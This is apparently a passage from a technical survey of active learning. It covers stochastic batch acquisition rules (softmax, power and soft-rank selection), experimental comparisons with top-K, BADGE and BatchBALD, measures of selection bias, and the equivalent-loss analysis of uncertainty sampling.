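- Soft-rank selection adds it to minus the logarithm of the example's rank r, where the highest score has rank 1. The probabilities are proportional to r^(−1/T).

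"Stochastic Batch Acquisition: A Simple Baseline for Deep Active Learning" describes power selection as the most sensible choice for entropy and BALD, because a score of zero means that the label would teach the model nothing. Softmax selection still gives such an example a small chance of being chosen. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the probabilities under power selection, but adding a constant does. Soft-rank selection uses only the order of the scores and ignores their size. This helps when the order is reliable but the values aren't, but it discards useful information when the values are good.

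Here are the first-draw shares of the easy, medium and hard groups under each rule, with the same pool as before and ties in rank broken at random:

| Rule | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 86 / 13 / 2 | 79 / 18 / 3 | 21 / 52 / 27 |
| Power | 63 / 32 / 5 | 25 / 62 / 13 | 0 / 41 / 59 |
| Soft-rank | 31 / 30 / 39 | 1 / 5 / 94 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

The same T has different effects under different rules, so a value tuned for one rule shouldn't be used for another. Soft-rank selection goes from a fairly even mixture to almost pure top-K when T halves. It would also favour the ten top-ranked examples just as strongly if all 1,000 scores were nearly equal. Softmax and power selection are most similar for scores near 1, where log s is roughly s − 1. For low scores, the selection probability falls much faster under power selection.

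An older and simpler idea is to pick the batch uniformly at random from a larger top slice of the ranking. *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021) tested this with BALD scores on a dataset of handwritten digits that contained every image twice, and power selection did better than uniform selection.

### Why top-K fails in batches

Suppose a pool contains ten nearly identical photographs of the same ambiguous animal. They all have about the same high score, so top-K selection takes all ten, although labelling one would teach the model most of what it could learn from the other nine. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) showed that top-K selection with BALD collects redundant examples in this way and sometimes does worse than random selection.

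BatchBALD scores the batch as a whole. It measures how much information all the labels in a batch would together give about the model's parameters, so a near-copy of an example already in the batch adds almost nothing. But the calculation involves every combination of labels that the batch could receive, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with batch size. In practice, BatchBALD rarely handles batches of more than five or ten examples.

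*Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposed another remedy, called BADGE. It computes the gradient each example would produce if the model's predicted label were correct, then picks a group of examples whose gradients are large and point in different directions. A large gradient indicates uncertainty, and different directions mean the examples would teach the model different things.

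In 2021, Kirsch and colleagues described the failure of top-K differently. Adding the K examples one at a time and retraining after each would change the scores along the way, so taking them all at once assumes that the ranking stays the same. But in their digit experiment, described in the previous section, the order of the top 1% reversed. The top 10% also lost any correlation with their original order, although the ranking of the whole test set stayed fairly stable. The scores are therefore least reliable for the highest-ranked examples, which are the ones top-K selects.

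They also tested how stale scores affect performance early in a run. They froze the scores of a model trained on 20 digits and continued selecting from them. The model kept pace with one-at-a-time selection until it had about 40 labels, then fell behind. The model with 120 labels did not fall behind, so they suggest that batches could start small and grow later, though they did not test this.

The Gumbel noise is meant to imitate these future changes. Setting T higher means expecting the scores to change more before the batch is complete. Kirsch and colleagues admit that they chose the Gumbel distribution mostly because it simplifies the mathematics. The noise is also a crude model because it is independent for each example, while the scores of near-copies fall together. Random selection makes it less likely that all ten animal photographs enter the batch, but the method does not detect that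 they are alike.

### The 2021 experiments

The main test used Repeated-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which each image appears four times, with a little random noise added to make the copies differ. It is a deliberately difficult case for top-K. The model was LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s, and each result came from five runs. With batches of ten and T = 1, all three random rules clearly beat top-K selection on BALD scores. They also beat BADGE, which had batches of 20 because it does better with larger ones, and came close to BatchBALD, which had batches of five. After tuning, with T = 0.125 for softmax and power selection, they beat BatchBALD too.

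The second dataset, MIO-TCD, is closer to ordinary data. It contains 500,000 images of vehicles from traffic cameras, with duplicates, compression damage, uneven class sizes and some images that are hard for anyone to identify. With 500 initial labels and 100 more per round, power selection with BALD scores performed almost the same as BADGE. Both did slightly better than top-K BALD and much better than uniform selection. Softmax and soft-rank selection were only about as good as top-K. The large advantage on Repeated-MNIST therefore seems to come mainly from its copies, and it shrinks on data with a more natural amount of repetition. The small differences are uncertain because each method had only three runs.

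Kirsch and colleagues also tested the methods on synthetic character images in which most characters were red and a few were blue. Power selection with BALD matched BADGE in accuracy, beat top-K, and left a smaller accuracy gap between the two colours. In another set, where a character's colour usually indicated its class, they worried that random selection would take too many examples that followed this misleading pattern, but they found no significant difference between the methods.

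Where random selection wins by a wide margin is in computing time. The table gives the seconds needed to choose a batch from 10,000 examples, leaving out training:

| Batch size | Top-K | Random rules | BADGE | BatchBALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 566 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 82.1 | 5,364 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 409.3 | 29,984 |

BatchBALD took more than eight hours to choose 500 examples in 2021 timings on eight processor cores. A faster machine would shorten all the timings, but selection time would still grow with batch size in the same way. Whether this matters depends on how much a label costs. If each label requires a week of laboratory work, eight hours of computing adds little.

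### How much the temperature mattered

Kirsch and colleagues concluded that softmax and power selection were "quite insensitive" to the temperature and that T = 1 generally works well, while soft-rank selection was much more sensitive. They recommended T = 1 as the default because tuning is rarely practical. A fair comparison of several temperatures requires a separate set of labels for each.

Changing T affects rank-based selection much more abruptly than score-based selection, which fits the table of shares above. At T = 1 on a ten-class problem, softmax selection can make one example at most ten times as likely to be selected as another.

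But "insensitive" is too strong for some of their results. The best temperature was 0.125 on Repeated-MNIST and almost always about 1 on the traffic and character images. With entropy scores, T = 0.125 did badly on the images with hidden characters, presumably because strongly preferring high scores brings back the unanswerable images, which have high entropy. Temperature had the clearest effect when the model had to estimate how much a treatment helps each individual. On synthetic data for this task, power selection at T = 10 behaved like random selection. The error fell as T fell, reached its lowest point at T = 0.2, and rose again as selection came closer to top-K. Over a wide range of temperatures in between, power selection beat both random and top-K selection. T = 1 seems a reasonable guess when tuning is impossible, but it isn't always near the best value.

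In their 2021 draft, Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues saw "no reason to continue using top-K acquisition". The published version, *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2023), is more cautious. In it they say that the simple rules "can even perform just as well" as BatchBALD and BADGE, and they ask when the more computationally demanding methods are worth using.

### What later studies found

Kalkanli, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025), in *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning*, compared the three rules with top-K on seven small classification datasets, using entropy scores and T = 1. Each run began with a single labelled example and continued to 100. The table gives the average test accuracy over eight runs with ordinary training, for four of the datasets:

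| Dataset | Batch size | Softmax | Power | Soft-rank | Top-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1 | 79% | 82% | 75% | 69% |
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 76% | 77% | 71% | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1 | 72% | 71% | 71% | 53% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 72% | 72% | 70% | 43% |
| Reuters (news) | 1 | 47% | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| Reuters (news) | 10 | 49% | 48% | 46% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 1 | 21% | 22% | 21% | 19% |
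| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 | 17% | 16% | 19% | 15% |

Top-K came last on all seven datasets at every batch size, even with one label per round, when a batch cannot contain duplicates and the scores cannot go stale. Always taking the most uncertain example must therefore have another problem. The most likely explanation is that a model trained on a handful of labels has poor uncertainty scores, and following them strictly selects an unrepresentative set of examples.

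Another possible explanation is that the random rules benefited from their randomness rather than from the scores. Softmax selection at T = 1 is close to uniform, and the comparison doesn't include plain random labelling. Zhao, Jiang and Chen (2024), in *Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning*, give some reason to suspect that the scores may not have helped. They started with ten labelled CIFAR-10 images, added ten per round, and found that none of the popular methods they tried reliably beat random selection below 100 labels.

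Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, disagree more directly with the claim that tuning is unnecessary. They tested batch methods on 11 datasets of images, text and tables, training a simple Bayesian classifier on features from large pretrained models. Gumbel noise was less effective without tuning, and they regard tuning as impractical in active learning. Their method builds the batch one example at a time. After choosing an example, it samples a label from the model's predictions, updates the model as if that label were real, and rescores the pool. It repeats this with several sets of sampled labels to average out the guesses. This deals with near-copies directly, because a sampled label for one lowers the scores of the rest. The method takes far more computation than adding noise, but retraining only the simple classifier and leaving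 the large model fixed keeps the computation manageable.

Results in medical imaging are also mixed. Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025), in *nnActive*, trained more than 7,500 models to outline organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans. Of the active learning methods they tried, which included power selection with BALD scores, plain predictive entropy did best overall. It probably also required the most work from annotators, because it tends to choose regions with more to outline.

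Other researchers have used the rules with scores that have little to do with entropy. *Active Learning to Guide Labeling Efforts for Question Difficulty Estimation* (2024) applies power selection to the variance of a model's predictions of question difficulty. Zhao and colleagues estimate how much each candidate label would reduce the model's loss and use the three rules at T = 1 to select batches based on those estimates. Kalkanli and colleagues add the selection probabilities to the training objective, which is possible because the random rules give every selected example a known probability. Correcting for the selection shift also requires these probabilities.

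*Large Discovery Models* (2026) extends the softmax rule to choosing which experiments to run. A language model proposes candidates, and the chance of selecting candidate x is proportional to p(x) · exp(η · a(x)), where p(x) is the probability the language model gave x, a(x) is the estimated value of the experiment and η = 1/T is a coldness. The method then uses Gumbel noise to pick a batch without duplicates. By the same algebra as before, the selection rule maximises the average value minus T times the KL divergence from the language model's proposals, instead of from a uniform draw. A high T therefore moves the selection back towards those proposals, which may be a better starting point than a uniform draw if most possible experiments are nonsense.

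## Measuring how far the selected data have shifted

The same temperature T can produce a mild preference for uncertain examples on one pool and a severe one on another, so T alone doesn't measure how unrepresentative the training set has become. One better measure is the error from using the average loss on the selected examples to estimate the population risk. Computing this error requires labels. Another is the distance between the selected inputs and the pool, which one can compute before labeling.

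### Active learning bias

Take a function f that nobody has fitted to the selected examples, and let L_m be its loss on the m-th of them. The usual estimate of its risk is the plain average

R̃ = (1/M) · Σ L_m

Selection involves chance, so R̃ varies from run to run. Farquhar and colleagues prove that its expected value is

E[R̃] = (1/M) · Σ μ_m

where μ_m is the expected loss of the m-th selected example. Under uniform selection every μ_m equals the true risk r, so R̃ is right on average. Under any other rule, the μ_m generally differ from r, and the active learning bias is the difference r − E[R̃]. Overfitting bias is a separate problem, because it arises only when f has been trained on the same examples.

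The sign of the bias depends on which examples the rule prefers. For a single draw with selection probabilities q(i) from a pool of N examples, the expected loss exceeds the pool's average loss by

Σ (q(i) − 1/N) · L_i = N · Cov(q, L)

where Cov is the covariance over the pool. The plain average is therefore too high if high-loss examples are more likely to be selected, and too low if they are less likely. Uncertain examples usually do have higher losses, so uncertainty sampling normally overestimates the risk. Farquhar and colleagues subtract the estimate from the true risk, which makes the bias negative in this case.

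Collecting more labels does not remove the bias if the pool grows in proportion to the labelled set. A model trained on the unweighted average loss will then not converge to the function with the lowest risk.

### Checks with a fixed function

In 2021, Farquhar and colleagues tested this by choosing a function in advance and estimating its risk from actively selected points. They first used a linear regression on 101 points, with five in a small cluster near x = −1 and the rest in two larger clusters. The true relation was curved and wavy, so no straight line could fit it. They selected points with a softmax that favoured those far from the points already selected. Over 1,000 runs, the plain average was biased at every sample size until the sample included the whole pool.

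The second test used a small neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from a deliberately difficult version of MNIST with 100 times as many zeros as nines and random labels on 10% of the images. With the network fixed, BALD scores determined which test images were used to estimate its risk. The plain average was again too high because it contained too many hard images, while two reweighted averages, PURE and LURE, removed the bias. On the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, the bias was small and the estimates varied a lot between runs.

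The bias depended on strong selection. Farquhar and colleagues used T = 0.0001, which they report as a "temperature" of 10,000. They also tried selecting points with probability proportional to the score, which is the power rule at T = 1. That was so close to uniform selection that neither the drawbacks nor the benefits of active learning were visible. T = 1, the default that Kirsch and colleagues recommend, can therefore produce almost no shift if the scores are similar enough.

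### The 1,000-example pool

Suppose the pool of 900 easy, 90 medium and 10 hard examples is used to evaluate a second classifier, trained on other data. Its average loss is 0.05 on the easy examples, 0.5 on the medium ones and 1.5 on the hard ones, so its true risk over the pool is 0.105. The table shows the estimate that the first draw gives on average:

| T | Estimated risk | Estimate ÷ true risk | KL from the pool (nats) |
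|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (uniform) | 0.105 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 3.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 8.0 | 2.10 |

At T = 0.1, the hard examples account for 69% of the estimate but only 14% of the true risk. The error shrinks in larger batches as the hard group runs out. With the batch shares from the previous section, the estimate at T = 0.1 is about 0.8 for a batch of 10, 0.6 for a batch of 50 and 0.3 for a batch of 200.

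The KL divergence is easier to interpret when converted to a number of examples. A draw with a divergence of D nats is as spread out as a uniform draw from N · e^(−D) examples. At T = 0.2 that is about 600 of the 1,000 examples, and at T = 0.1 it is about 120.

The divergence depends only on the selection probabilities, not on the losses. If a classifier had the same loss on every example, the bias would be zero at both temperatures, but the KL column would be unchanged. The divergence still limits how large the bias can be. If every loss lies between 0 and B, Pinsker's inequality implies that the bias is at most B · √(KL/2). For B = 1.5 and T = 0.2, this limit is 0.76, and the actual bias is 0.27. At T = 0.1, the limit is larger than B, so it is useless because the bias can't exceed B anyway.

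If the model that produced the entropy scores is well calibrated, each score equals the model's expected loss on that example. Subtracting the pool's average score from the draw's average score therefore gives the gap in expected loss without any labels. The result is only as accurate as the calibration, and the method fails where the model is confidently wrong.

### Class balance

The simplest comparison without labels uses the model's predicted classes in the selected batch and in the remaining pool. The enrichment ratio of a class is its share of the batch divided by its share of the pool. A ratio of 2 means the loop selects the class twice as often as a uniform draw would.

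Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, calculated these ratios from true labels, which they already had for all 10,000 training photographs. They used least-confidence scores and top-K selection to grow the labelled set from 1% to 40% of the photographs. In the first round, the "Mixed" cloud class, with only 348 photographs, had an enrichment ratio of 6.26, so it made up about a fifth of the batch. The method under-selected clear sky in every round. In the last round, nearly three-quarters of the selected photographs came from two cloud classes that look alike.

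This large shift had little effect on overall accuracy. Active learning was about one percentage point worse than random selection at 3% and 5% of the labels, and the two were nearly equal from 10% onwards. The random baseline was strong because it used the true labels to keep the classes in proportion. The effect on individual classes was larger. At 40% of the labels, the F1 score for Mixed rose from 0.376 to 0.511, while the score for Altocumulus fell from 0.625 to 0.586.

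The pool has no labels, and predicted classes are least reliable for the examples that uncertainty sampling prefers. Comparing true labels in the batch with predictions in the pool would mix the shift caused by selection with the model's mistakes, so it is better to use predictions for both.

Class counts also miss any shift within a class. If half of each group in the 1,000-example pool were positive, the classes would stay balanced at every temperature, even when the KL divergence over examples was 2.10 nats. The divergence between class shares can never exceed the divergence between the distributions over examples, so a small divergence between class shares is weak evidence that the data have shifted little.

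### Two studies that disagree about class bias

Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019), in *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*, found little harmful bias in 2,304 experiments on eight text datasets, each with 120,000 to 3.6 million training texts. They compared their main model, a small neural text classifier called FastText.zip, with naive Bayes, a much simpler statistical model. With both models, they usually selected texts by entropy.

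They measured class bias by the entropy of the class labels, which is highest when all classes are equally common. On Sogou News, which has five classes, the maximum is 1.61 nats. Batches selected with FastText averaged 1.56 nats, and those selected with naive Bayes averaged 1.15. Because the pool was balanced, the KL divergence of a batch's class shares from the pool's equals the maximum entropy minus the batch's entropy, which averages 0.05 nats for FastText and 0.46 for naive Bayes. The complete samples were nearly balanced, with an entropy of 1.59 nats for FastText and 1.57 for naive Bayes, probably because successive batches favoured different classes.

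The inputs had shifted a great deal, however. Prabhu and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on certain training examples, called support vectors. On four datasets, active selection found between 45% and 86% of the support vectors, while random selection found between 9% and 21%. They call this bias desirable because examples near the boundary are useful for training.

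They also found that FastText runs starting from different seed sets selected many of the same texts, with overlaps of 43% to 80%, where chance would give less than 4%. The selection is therefore stable, but it may not be representative, because runs that all miss the same texts would also have a high overlap.

Krishnan, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Sampling Bias and Improving Robustness in Active Learning*, reached a less favourable conclusion about existing methods. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, on three datasets over ten rounds of selection. Their bias score is one minus the ratio of the selected classes' entropy to the entropy of balanced classes, so 0 means perfect balance and 1 means every example has the same class. Prabhu and colleagues' batches from Sogou News would score about 0.03 with FastText and 0.29 with naive Bayes.

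The most important difference between the two scores is what they compare the sample with. Prabhu and colleagues compared it with the pool, which on their balanced datasets was the same as comparing it with perfect balance. Krishnan and colleagues always compared it with perfect balance, so even random selection counts as biased on SVHN, their unbalanced dataset. By the same measure, a large random sample from Farquhar and colleagues' unbalanced digits would score about 0.21 despite having no selection shift.

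The remedies proposed by Krishnan and colleagues select an equal number of examples from each predicted class, preferring those whose features least resemble the labelled examples of that class. This lowered their bias score but does not remove active learning bias, because on SVHN it moves the training set further from the class shares of the pool. That may be a good choice if every class matters equally, but it makes the plain average a worse estimate of the population risk. All the methods they tested, including ordinary entropy sampling, were more accurate than random selection, so the imbalance they found had not cancelled the benefit of active learning.

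Neither study measured active learning bias itself, which would have required comparing a fixed function's average loss on the selected examples with its true risk.

### Distance in feature space

A network's internal features give a finer comparison than its predicted classes. Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, measure the gap between a selected set S and a reference set D by

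FD(S) = (1/|D|) · Σ min (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(z)))

where φ gives an example's features, the sum runs over x in D, and the minimum is over z in S. In words, it is the average distance from each reference example to the nearest selected one. They also use a label discrepancy, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class shares of the two sets, but that requires labels for the whole pool.

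They tracked both quantities as the labelled set grew on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Up to about 5,000 labels, the selection methods differed clearly, and TypiClust, which chooses typical examples from dense clusters, performed best and had the smallest discrepancies. Beyond about 30,000 labels, the discrepancies were nearly the same for all methods, and uncertainty-based and hybrid methods gave the highest accuracy. With pretrained features, the last phase began at about 11,000 labels instead of 37,900. This suggests that selection shift matters most early in a run, when the uncertainty scores are also least reliable.

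FD can miss a serious shift because it counts only the nearest selected example. A single example from a region covers that region, however many others come from elsewhere. Adding 1,000 examples near the decision boundary can lower FD but never raise it, even though it makes the sample less representative. If the easy examples in the 1,000-example pool are similar to one another, a few of them will keep the average distance low while the risk estimate remains several times too high.

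Average and maximum distance can rank selection methods differently. *Core-set* selection chooses examples so that no pool example is far from a selected one. *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (2026) compares it with random selection on MNIST. With batches of 128, the two measures ranked the methods in opposite orders in every repetition, whichever distance formula was used. Core-set selection was less accurate than random selection when the distances used no labels, which is evidence against using the maximum distance as a guide.

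### A classifier that tells selected examples from the pool

Another approach is to train a classifier to separate selected examples from a random sample of the pool, then test it on examples held out from both. The usual summary is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random selected example above a random pool example. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart. In the 1,000-example pool, the best possible classifier would reach 0.70 for draws at T = 0.2 and 0.92 at T = 0.1.

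Unlike the average distance, this test detects over-representation as well as gaps. But the result depends on the classifier and its inputs, and with only 100 selected examples a moderate shift is easy to miss. A high AUC is also unsurprising if the inputs include the uncertainty score, because that score decided the selection and lets the classifier separate a top-K batch almost perfectly. It is more useful to leave the score out and look at which examples the classifier identifies most easily. These may be blurred images or texts from one source.

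### When the pool itself is unrepresentative

All of these measures compare the selected examples with the pool, so they miss any difference between the pool and the data the model will be used on. In the cloud dataset, the Mixed class made up 3.5% of the training photographs but 6.7% of the test photographs. Selecting more Mixed photographs moved the training set towards the test data at first, though every comparison with the pool would have counted this as shift.

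Farquhar and colleagues found at least two applied papers that justified active learning on the grounds that their data were already unrepresentative. As they point out, that argument holds only if the selected examples represent the population better than the pool does, and uncertainty sampling isn't designed to select such examples.

*Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) tests the effect of such a mismatch directly. Its models assigned each pixel of an image to one of two classes, and the study varied the class shares in the pool and the test set separately. On two of the three datasets, entropy and core-set selection were never significantly worse than random selection. Their significant gains came mostly when one class was rare in the pool, and changing the test set's class shares made little difference.

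### Missed clusters

In Dasgupta and Hsu's example of four groups on a line, the second group holds 5% of the population, and the loop never selects anything from it. Suppose the loop has 200 labels, five from the two large outer groups and 195 from the third group. Most of the measures above give no useful warning:

- The model makes no mistakes on the labelled points, but its true error is 5%. Here the plain average is too low, because the examples with high loss have no chance of selection.
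- The model predicts "positive" for 47.5% of the population and for about half of the labelled points, so the classes look balanced.
- A classifier can easily tell the labelled points from the population, but mostly because the outer groups are nearly absent from the labelled set. That absence is harmless, since the model classifies both of them correctly.

The share of clusters that the loop has reached, here three out of four, does reveal the problem. *Dirichlet Active Learning* (2023) plots this share after each round and connects slow exploration with poor accuracy. The measure works only if the clustering separates the overlooked group from its neighbours, and nobody knows in advance whether it does.

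The same thing can happen in the 1,000-example pool. Suppose the scoring model and the second classifier are both 98% sure of the wrong answer on 50 of the 900 easy examples, giving a loss of 3.9 on each. The second classifier's true risk rises from 0.105 to about 0.30, but the estimate from a draw at T = 0.1 rises only from 0.84 to 0.86. A batch of 50 at that temperature contains seven or eight easy examples on average, so it has about a one-in-three chance of including any of the misclassified ones, compared with 92% for a uniform batch of the same size.

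*A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016) describes a similar failure on a synthetic dataset. The few initial labels put the decision boundary in completely the wrong place, and most methods then kept selecting points near it. Random selection did far better than all but one of them.

One remedy is to consider every classifier that is still plausible instead of only the best one. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning* (2011), explains a method for the stream setting that requests a label only when plausible classifiers disagree about a point. In the four-group example, after five labels from the outer groups, any threshold between those groups is still plausible. These thresholds disagree about the second group, so the method requests labels there. Where the plausible classifiers agree, the method uses their shared prediction as the label and keeps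 the point in the training set, so the mix of inputs stays the same as in the stream. Some of these labels may be wrong, but each wrong label adds the same error to every remaining classifier, so their ranking by error doesn't change.

For a neural network, the set of plausible classifiers is far too large to track, so ensembles and BALD approximate it with a few models. Those models can share a mistake, as with the fluorine compounds.

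Dasgupta and Hsu proposed sampling by cluster instead. Their method groups the pool into a tree of clusters, labels random points from each, and splits any cluster whose labels are mixed. It then uses fewer labels on nearly pure clusters. Because the points within a cluster are chosen at random, their labels give a fair estimate of that cluster's label proportions. The method can still waste labels on noise. If one cluster has 50% minority labels and another has 5%, it samples the first ten times as often, even if splitting that cluster further would not help.

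A simpler safeguard is to choose some examples uniformly at random. Farquhar and colleagues did this in one version of the regression test, picking a random point 10% of the time. In the four-group example, this would give each label a 0.5% chance of coming from the second group. The chance of reaching that group at least once would be 63% over 200 labels and 92% over 500.

Even if the loop finds the second group, a model trained on the plain average would keep its current threshold. Among 200 labels, the expected number from the second group is only one, compared with about 90 from the third group that the better threshold would misclassify.

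## What a model optimises when it trains on uncertain examples

Because of active learning bias, a model trained on the unweighted average loss over its selected examples doesn't in general converge to the function with the lowest risk. It may still converge to another function, and in many cases one can work out which. When the program selects by uncertainty between two classes, the model in effect minimises something close to its error rate, so a badly wrong prediction adds little more to the objective than a slightly wrong one. When the program selects by loss, badly wrong predictions dominate the objective instead.

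### The equivalent loss

Liu and Li (2023), in *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss*, start from the stream setting with a very simple form of training. When an example x arrives, the program requests its label with probability U(θ, x), where θ stands for the model's current parameters and U is an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. If it gets the label y, it changes the parameters by −η · ∇L(θ; x, y), one step of gradient descent. Here L is the training loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is a small step size. If it doesn't request the label, the parameters stay the same. Averaged over the random decision, the change is

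−η · U(θ, x) · ∇L(θ; x, y)

Now suppose there is a function L̃ with

∇L̃ = U · ∇L

Training on the selected examples with the loss L therefore has the same average effect as taking ordinary gradient steps on L̃ over every example in the stream. Liu and Li call L̃ the equivalent loss.

The pool setting gives almost the same result. If the program draws one example with probability proportional to U, as power selection does at T = 1, the average step is a gradient step on the pool's average L̃, divided by the average U over the pool.

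For two classes, one can find L̃ by integration. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the true label. The usual loss is −log p, which changes at a rate of −1/p as p changes. The least-confidence score is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Multiplying the two and integrating gives

L̃ = log 2 − p, if p is below ½

L̃ = −log p − (1 − p), if p is ½ or more

For wrong predictions, the equivalent loss no longer contains a logarithm. It is 0.19 when the model gives the true label a probability of 50%, 0.59 at 10% and 0.68 at 1%, compared with 0.69, 2.3 and 4.6 under the usual loss. Lowering the probability from 10% to 1% adds 2.3 to the usual loss but only 0.09 to the equivalent loss.

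Under the threshold rule, the program requests a label only when the model's raw output lies between −γ and γ, where 0 is the decision boundary. The equivalent loss is the usual one inside this band and constant on each side of it. With γ = 1.5, the band covers predictions between about 18% and 82%. Outside the band, the loss is 1.70 for every wrong prediction, however wrong, and 0.20 for every correct one.

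With three or more classes, an equivalent loss may not exist. Liu and Li show that for one to exist, predictions with the same loss must have essentially the same uncertainty U. Entropy fails this condition. If the model gives the true class 50%, the loss is 0.69 however it divides the rest, but the entropy is 0.74 if the other two classes get 49% and 1%, and 1.04 if they get 25% each. With entropy, training still has an average step, but that step isn't the gradient of any function, so the model isn't minimising any single loss.

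### The same best prediction, a different compromise

Take one fixed input whose label is positive with probability π, and let q be the model's predicted probability of a positive label. The expected equivalent loss changes with q at the rate

U(q) · (q − π) / (q · (1 − q))

Without selection, the formula is the same except that it lacks U. Since U is positive, it can't change the sign, so the lowest point is at q = π either way. A model flexible enough to fit every input separately therefore has the same best prediction with or without selection. Under the threshold rule, U is zero outside the band. The best prediction still has the right class, but once the model is sure enough to leave the band, training no longer determines the exact probability.

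Selection does change the fit of a restricted model, as it did for the straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose a logistic regression has a single parameter θ and predicts a positive label with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θx)). Half of the examples have x = 1, and 60% of them are positive. The other half have x = 3, and 95% of them are positive. No value of θ matches both percentages. Ordinary training gives θ = 0.81, which predicts 69% and 92%. Least-confidence selection gives θ = 0.68, which predicts 66% and 89%. The first group's predictions are closer to 50%, so the program selects from it more often, and the model fits that group better and the second group worse.

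### Why confidently wrong examples lose their influence

The loss of a logistic regression is convex, or bowl-shaped, so gradient descent with small enough steps reaches the bottom from any starting point. The equivalent loss under uncertainty sampling often isn't convex, because the sampling tends to skip confidently wrong examples, whose large gradients would otherwise change the model a lot.

The sampling temperature decides whether the large gradient or the low chance of selection wins. In logistic regression, an example changes the model's raw output in proportion to 1 − p. Multiplying this by the example's chance of selection gives its average influence. The table shows this influence for softmax selection on entropy, relative to an example with a 50–50 prediction:

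| Probability given to the true label | Uniform | T = 1 | T = 0.2 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 1.05 | 0.08 | 0.003 |

Under uniform selection, an example's influence on training grows as the model's prediction gets worse, as a convex loss requires. At T = 0.1, a prediction that gives the true label 1% has about 1/300 of the influence of one that gives it 50%. The equivalent loss at this temperature is almost flat for badly wrong predictions, so a model can leave a whole group of examples on the wrong side of its boundary because they barely affect training. This happens to the second group in Dasgupta and Hsu's example.

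Some combinations of loss and score keep the equivalent loss convex. One is the squared hinge loss, used in some support vector machines, with the score 1/(1 + μ|s|), where s is the raw output and μ lies between 0 and 1. The ordinary hinge loss is made of straight segments, and Liu and Li prove that its equivalent loss is non-convex for any score of this kind that falls with distance from the boundary.

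For the convex cases, a 2026 revision of the paper derives upper bounds on the excess error of uncertainty sampling and random labelling at the same expected number of labels. The leading term for uncertainty sampling is never larger, and it is about 27% smaller when the average chance of selection is half the highest chance. However, a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The comparison also assumes that the model can reach the lowest possible equivalent loss, which excludes the restricted models for which selection changes the compromise. Logistic regression with entropy or least-confidence scores is excluded too, because its equivalent loss isn't convex.

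### Uncertainty sampling and the error rate

People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, also called the zero-one loss because each example counts as 0 if predicted correctly and 1 if not. Training can't minimise the error rate directly, since a small change in the parameters usually leaves every prediction on the training set unchanged. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, showed that uncertainty sampling approximately minimises the error rate.

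Moving the decision boundary slightly changes only the predictions in the thin strip it crosses. If most labels in that strip disagree with the current predictions, the move lowers the error rate. The labels next to the boundary therefore show which way to move it, and these are the labels that uncertainty sampling collects. Training on them moves the boundary in approximately that direction, because the usual losses are almost linear close to it. Each selected example pushes the boundary about equally hard, positive examples one way and negative examples the other, so the larger group determines which way it moves.

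In symbols, if the program accepts examples whose raw output is within about r of zero, the expected gradient on a selected example is

E[∇L] = c · ∇Z_r(θ)

where c is a positive number and Z_r is a smoothed error rate. An example counts as 0 in Z_r if the prediction is right by a margin larger than r, as 1 if it is wrong by more than r, and as something in between otherwise. As r shrinks, Z_r approaches the true error rate. Liu and Li's threshold loss has the same shape when the band is narrow, since it is flat, then nearly straight, then flat again.

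Mussmann and Liang's result also covers the usual loop, in which the model retrains on all its labels after each new one. The old parameters minimised the old total loss, so its gradient there was zero. Once the new example is added, the gradient at the old parameters is just the gradient of that example's loss. Retraining therefore moves the parameters by −P⁻¹ · ∇L(new example), where P is a matrix describing the curvature of the total loss. The word "preconditioned" in the paper's title refers to the multiplication by P⁻¹. P grows with the labelled set, so the steps get smaller.

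With strong enough regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), each step provably lowers Z_r on average unless its slope is already close to zero, and the parameters converge to a point where Z_r is flat. The proofs assume a loss that is exactly linear near the boundary. The logistic loss isn't, but the resulting error is small when r is small.

The smoothed error rate is not convex, so it can have several local minima, and the one the model reaches depends on where it starts. In the four-group example, moving the threshold left from the middle of the third group raises the error from 5% to 7.5% before it falls to 2.5%, and the loop never gets past that peak.

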